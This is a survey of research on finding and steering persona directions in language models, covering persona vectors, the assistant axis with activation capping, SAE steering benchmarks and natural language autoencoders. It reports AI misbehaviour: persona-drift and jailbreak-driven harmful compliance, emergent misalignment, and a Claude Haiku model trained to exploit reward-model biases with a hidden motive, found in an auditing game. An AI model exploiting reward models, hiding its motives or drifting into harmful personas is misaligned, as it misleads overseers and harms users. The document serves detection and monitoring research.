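Nadaf found persona directions without an SAE, by comparing a model's activations under two descriptions of a writer. Finding directions from contrasting examples takes far less compute than training a dictionary of a hundred thousand latents. An SAE is worth the extra compute only if it finds characters that nobody thought to look for, or steers more precisely than a simple difference of averages.

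### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each one is a direction for a single trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies the method to exam answers, gives the recipe:

1. Write system prompts that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite, with five wordings of each.
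2. Ask the model the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the answer tokens for each kind of prompt, and subtract one average from the other.

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) when the prompts ask for an evil character and (1, 1) when they ask for a kind one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (4, 1). If the first number represents malice and the second a theatrical tone, the vector contains some of both, because the model became more theatrical when it played someone evil. The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets of answers.

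To monitor a trait, researchers take the dot product of new activations with the trait's persona vector and check whether it rises during a conversation or after fine-tuning. *VSPO* (2026) describes people using persona vectors to detect and counteract such shifts. Subtracting the vector while the model answers weakens the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to learn the trait to fit the data, and removes the vector afterwards.

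Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also leaves refusals unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths, and the answers stayed coherent.

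Refusals changed a great deal, however. On a standard set of harmful requests, the hallucination vector cut Llama's compliance rate from 61% to 22% and the 7B Qwen model's from 72% to 4%. It had a much smaller effect on hallucination itself, which fell only to 95% and 77%, respectively. Part of the drop in compliance may have come from reversing earlier damage, because training on hallucination data had already weakened the models' refusals. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of the requests after that training, but with only 8% after training on sycophancy data.

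The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. Llama's compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be chance. The drop after hallucination steering is much too large to be chance, and it occurred in all three models.

Extracting a persona vector also requires someone to name the trait and a model that will act it out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract a direction for some traits. A vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked instead, so in those cases the direction existed even though the prompts had not revealed it.

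### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, with 1,200 answers for each role. An AI judge removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. They then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers to get a vector for that character.

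They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the characters differ most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with roles like reviewer and consultant at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant sat almost at the edge of this direction but nearer the middle of the next nine. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis more simply, as the assistant's average activation minus the average over all the characters the model fully played:

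a = h̄_assistant − h̄_roles

Steering Llama and Gemma strongly away from the assistant direction produced mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, and in the role of an economist it claimed to come from São Paulo. Steering GPT-4o away from OpenAI's assistant latent had a similar effect, making its answers abstract and whimsical. The agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the assistant direction is real, and it also means that an SAE isn't needed to find it.

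Researchers can use the axis to track a model's persona through a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AIs are conscious. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), so a single message can move a model a long way.

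Models further from the assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon gives many harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character but doesn't identify the new one, which a villain latent could in principle do.

To stop the drift, the researchers cap the activation. If a has length 1 and τ is the lowest reading they allow, then

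h ← h − a · min(⟨h, a⟩ − τ, 0)

If τ is 4, an activation with a reading of 6 stays unchanged. For a reading of 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3a and raises the reading to 4. Unlike ordinary steering, this method leaves activations unchanged while the model behaves normally.

Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the benefit might be smaller on new jailbreaks. Capping might also make the model less willing to play a harmless character such as a ghost, which the four benchmarks don't measure.

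### A direction for misalignment

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction for misalignment itself by extracting a difference of averages from models that had become misaligned on different datasets. According to Li and colleagues, the cosine similarities between the resulting directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo's team took this as a sign that different kinds of bad data lead to one shared representation.

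Nadaf describes two tests of the direction. Removing it from the activations at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, but removing it just from what the fine-tuned weights add to the residual stream cut them only to 13%. Nadaf's own attempt to block weight updates failed in much the same way.

A single direction may switch off misalignment in a known model more completely than a small set of latents, since some misalignment remained after Arditi and Chen removed their ten Llama latents. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough.

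The evidence that the direction is universal is weaker. Nadaf points out that every model in Soligo's study was lightly fine-tuned from the same released model, so the similarity may come partly from a common starting point. Li and colleagues' results for insecure code show that the directions don't always match. A single direction also can't distinguish a model that has become a sadist from one that has become a careless adviser, whereas GPT-4o's persona latents at least produced different patterns of misbehaviour.

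### AxBench and the case against SAEs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with several other methods for detecting a concept in text and for making a model work the concept into its answers. The tests covered two layers in each of the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer.

For steering, an AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a method can't score well by just repeating the concept's name. The researchers tested every method on the same concepts with the same judge. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

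The methods received different information. Those that learn from labels had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The SAE had no labelled examples, but the concepts were descriptions of its own latents. If a description was wrong, steering with that latent missed the described concept and lowered the SAE's score, while the other methods learned from examples written to match the description.

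The table gives steering scores for the 9B model. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning, ReFT-r1 is a direction trained on labelled examples to both detect and steer, and the difference of averages works like a persona vector. The last two rows come from a reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025).

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
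| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench ran it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the reply, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the reply, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAEs also did badly at detection, where differences of averages were among the best methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better and took little compute, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise reports no consistent gain from adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of simpler ones.

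These results are strong evidence against using an SAE to detect something researchers can already label. They matter less for finding a character nobody has named, since training a probe requires examples of what it should detect.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that activate on certain words from latents that make the model produce certain words. One latent in their study activates on the word "primary", but steering with it only makes the model repeat "school". Another activates most strongly on words that aren't about hair but promotes words for hair, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

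To find latents of the useful kind, they compute an output score. They take the 20 tokens that best match a latent's decoder direction, run the model on "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and look at whichever of the tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r among |V| tokens and probability p, the score is

S = (1 − r/|V|) · p

minus the same quantity without steering. The hair latent scores 0.81, and the "primary" latent scores almost zero. Latents that responded to words were mostly in the early layers, and those that produced them in the later ones.

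Keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE's scores to 0.546 and 0.470, and at layer 31 it beat every other method that steers with directions. Selection explains only part of this improvement. In Arad and colleagues' runs, the SAE scored 0.387 at layer 31 without selection, compared with 0.140 in AxBench, so most of the improvement at that layer must come from other differences in how they ran the test. The scores with selection also exclude every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500 concepts.

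The output score may suit personas badly, because it rewards a latent for making a particular word likely straight away.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) went further in the subtitle of *Steering LLMs?*, saying that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They relabeled latents from layers 17 and 32 of the same 9B model with Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball". A latent got a label if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, with 20 instructions per strength.

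On several Stack Exchange sites, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. A random sample of latents with their old labels scored about as poorly as before, so most of the gain seems to come from better labels and better selection of latents. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference.

The comparison with LoRA isn't equal, because LoRA's scores come from AxBench's own concepts, which are often clumsier. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen used the simpler tags, and LoRA might have improved too. They show that SAE latents with accurate labels steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that the latents beat LoRA on the same concepts. They are also frank about the practical value of steering, which they call an exercise in "controlled damage" to the model.

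None of these benchmarks tested characters, unlike the study of 26 fictional characters, in which SAE vectors had no consistent advantage.

### Splitting a steering vector into parts

A contrast is good at finding a chosen trait but mixes it with others. Several researchers have combined it with an SAE, which separates things well but doesn't identify which ones matter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) starts from a probe's direction and looks for latents that point the same way. These steered about as well as the latents with the highest statistical scores, which suggests that searching by score alone misses useful pieces of a split feature.

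Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use an SAE to decompose a steering vector. One of their examples is a vector for medical language in Qwen2.5-7B. They collected activations from answers to biomedical questions and from answers to everyday instructions, about 8,000 of each. The ordinary steering vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

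To split it, they paired each medical activation with the most similar everyday one and subtracted. This cancels much of what the two tokens share and leaves mostly the medical context. They then trained a very small SAE, with 16 latents and about four active at a time, on these differences. Its decoder has no bias term, so it must build each difference entirely from its latents' directions. Finally, they steered the model with each direction, had an AI judge describe what changed, and discarded directions with unclear, irrelevant or duplicate effects.

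Four directions remained at layer 20. Each added talk of a different subject: cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatments, research studies and their findings, or diseases and complications. The whole vector added all four unpredictably. Depending on the instruction, it could bring in immune signalling, mouse models or even the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

To measure this, the researchers steered 128 answers, had a judge name the main concept added to each, and compared the names using a text-embedding model. The average similarity was 0.205 for the whole vector and 0.329 for the four parts. The parts are purer, but far from perfect. For example, one of the concepts the judge named for the cell-signalling direction was "repetitive gibberish text".

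Knowing the parts makes it possible to edit the vector. Suppose someone wants medical language without the constant references to studies. If v is the vector, u is the research direction, and both have length 1, the edit is

v′ = v − ⟨v, u⟩u

If the vector's dot product with u is 0.5, the edit subtracts half of u. If the treatment direction has a dot product of 0.3 with u, the vector's dot product with that direction also falls, by 0.15. The team doesn't claim that its directions are at right angles, so an edit can still have small side effects. When the team tried such an edit on a different vector, the effect was large in one of four combinations of model and layer, small in two and absent in the other.

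Singular value decomposition, a standard method that needs no training, gave parts with higher average consistency than the SAE did in five of eight comparisons. The SAE's advantage was that adding latents produced finer parts, which adding singular vectors mostly did not. The SAE's parts also depend on the random seed and the number of latents. Even so, splitting persona vectors this way looks sensible. A vector for "evil" might split into cruelty, deceit and a theatrical manner, and researchers could then test which of these a fine-tuned model has picked up.

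### Describing activations in words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. As with an SAE, training rewards a small reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², but the information has to pass through a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents.

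The pair could score well by inventing a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalise descriptions that stray too far from normal writing. By the end of training, the descriptions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French did little harm, which is good evidence that the meaning of the text carries most of the information.

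The main test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit biases that it believed were present in reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data included a made-up academic study claiming that reward models favor chocolate. Another AI model investigated this version and won if it found the motive behind the odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

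In this game, the SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A persona also connects many habits, so an SAE trained on ordinary text might miss an unusual persona in the same way.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Both tools were trained on general text, but the one that writes descriptions began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the made-up study. Some of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge rather than the activation. The choice of layer also mattered, since the descriptions from a version trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

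Descriptions often include false details. When asked about a poem, the tool quoted phrases that weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over specific claims, and to trust claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) asks how strongly a good reconstruction score supports any single claim. This is a fair concern because the score applies to the whole description.

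*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the deeper problem that a description may say more than the activation encodes. Anthropic reports that on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. But the pattern would be the same if the activations encoded only "this prompt looks artificial." Similarly, a description that mentions a villain might reflect a grim subject rather than the character the model is playing.

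People can also steer a model by editing a description. In one experiment, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written poem, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time, sometimes with odd wording.

Comparing two versions of a model is probably the most promising use of natural language autoencoders for studying personas. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of fine-tuned copies that each concealed a secret word. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most copies. Researchers might use the same procedure on an emergently misaligned model to identify the character that training strengthened, although a secret word is much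 simpler than a character.

Compute is a serious limit. Training the pair for a 27B model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging activations over many tokens so that one description could cover a longer passage. Averaging hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one point, but it helped reveal that a model was making up facts throughout a passage. A persona should be more like the made-up facts because it persists. They also found that rewarding true claims near the end of training made descriptions more accurate, while training for longer made some auditing scores worse.

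The table compares the methods for work on personas. The evidence comes from different models and tasks, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Method | Labels or examples needed | Finding unexpected traits | Precision of steering | Side effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | None for training, but tests to choose latents | Possible if the dictionary has a suitable latent | Varies greatly between latents | Incoherence, and effects the label doesn't predict | High to train, low to use |
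| Persona vector | About 100 answers on each side of a named trait | Poor | Strong, but may mix traits | Can change refusals | Low |
| Assistant axis with capping | Hundreds of roles, 1,200 answers each | Shows drift but not the new character | Coarse | No overall loss on four benchmarks | Moderate to build, low to use |
| Misalignment direction | A model that is already misaligned | Poor | Strong in its own model, unreliable in others | Can worsen a different model | Low |
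| Steering vector split by an SAE | Thousands of answers on each side | Only within the chosen contrast | Finer than the whole vector | Edits can affect overlapping parts | Moderate, with many calls to AI judges |
| Natural language autoencoder | Written summaries to start training | Good, but with false details | Worked about half the time in one test | Odd or broken wording | Very high |
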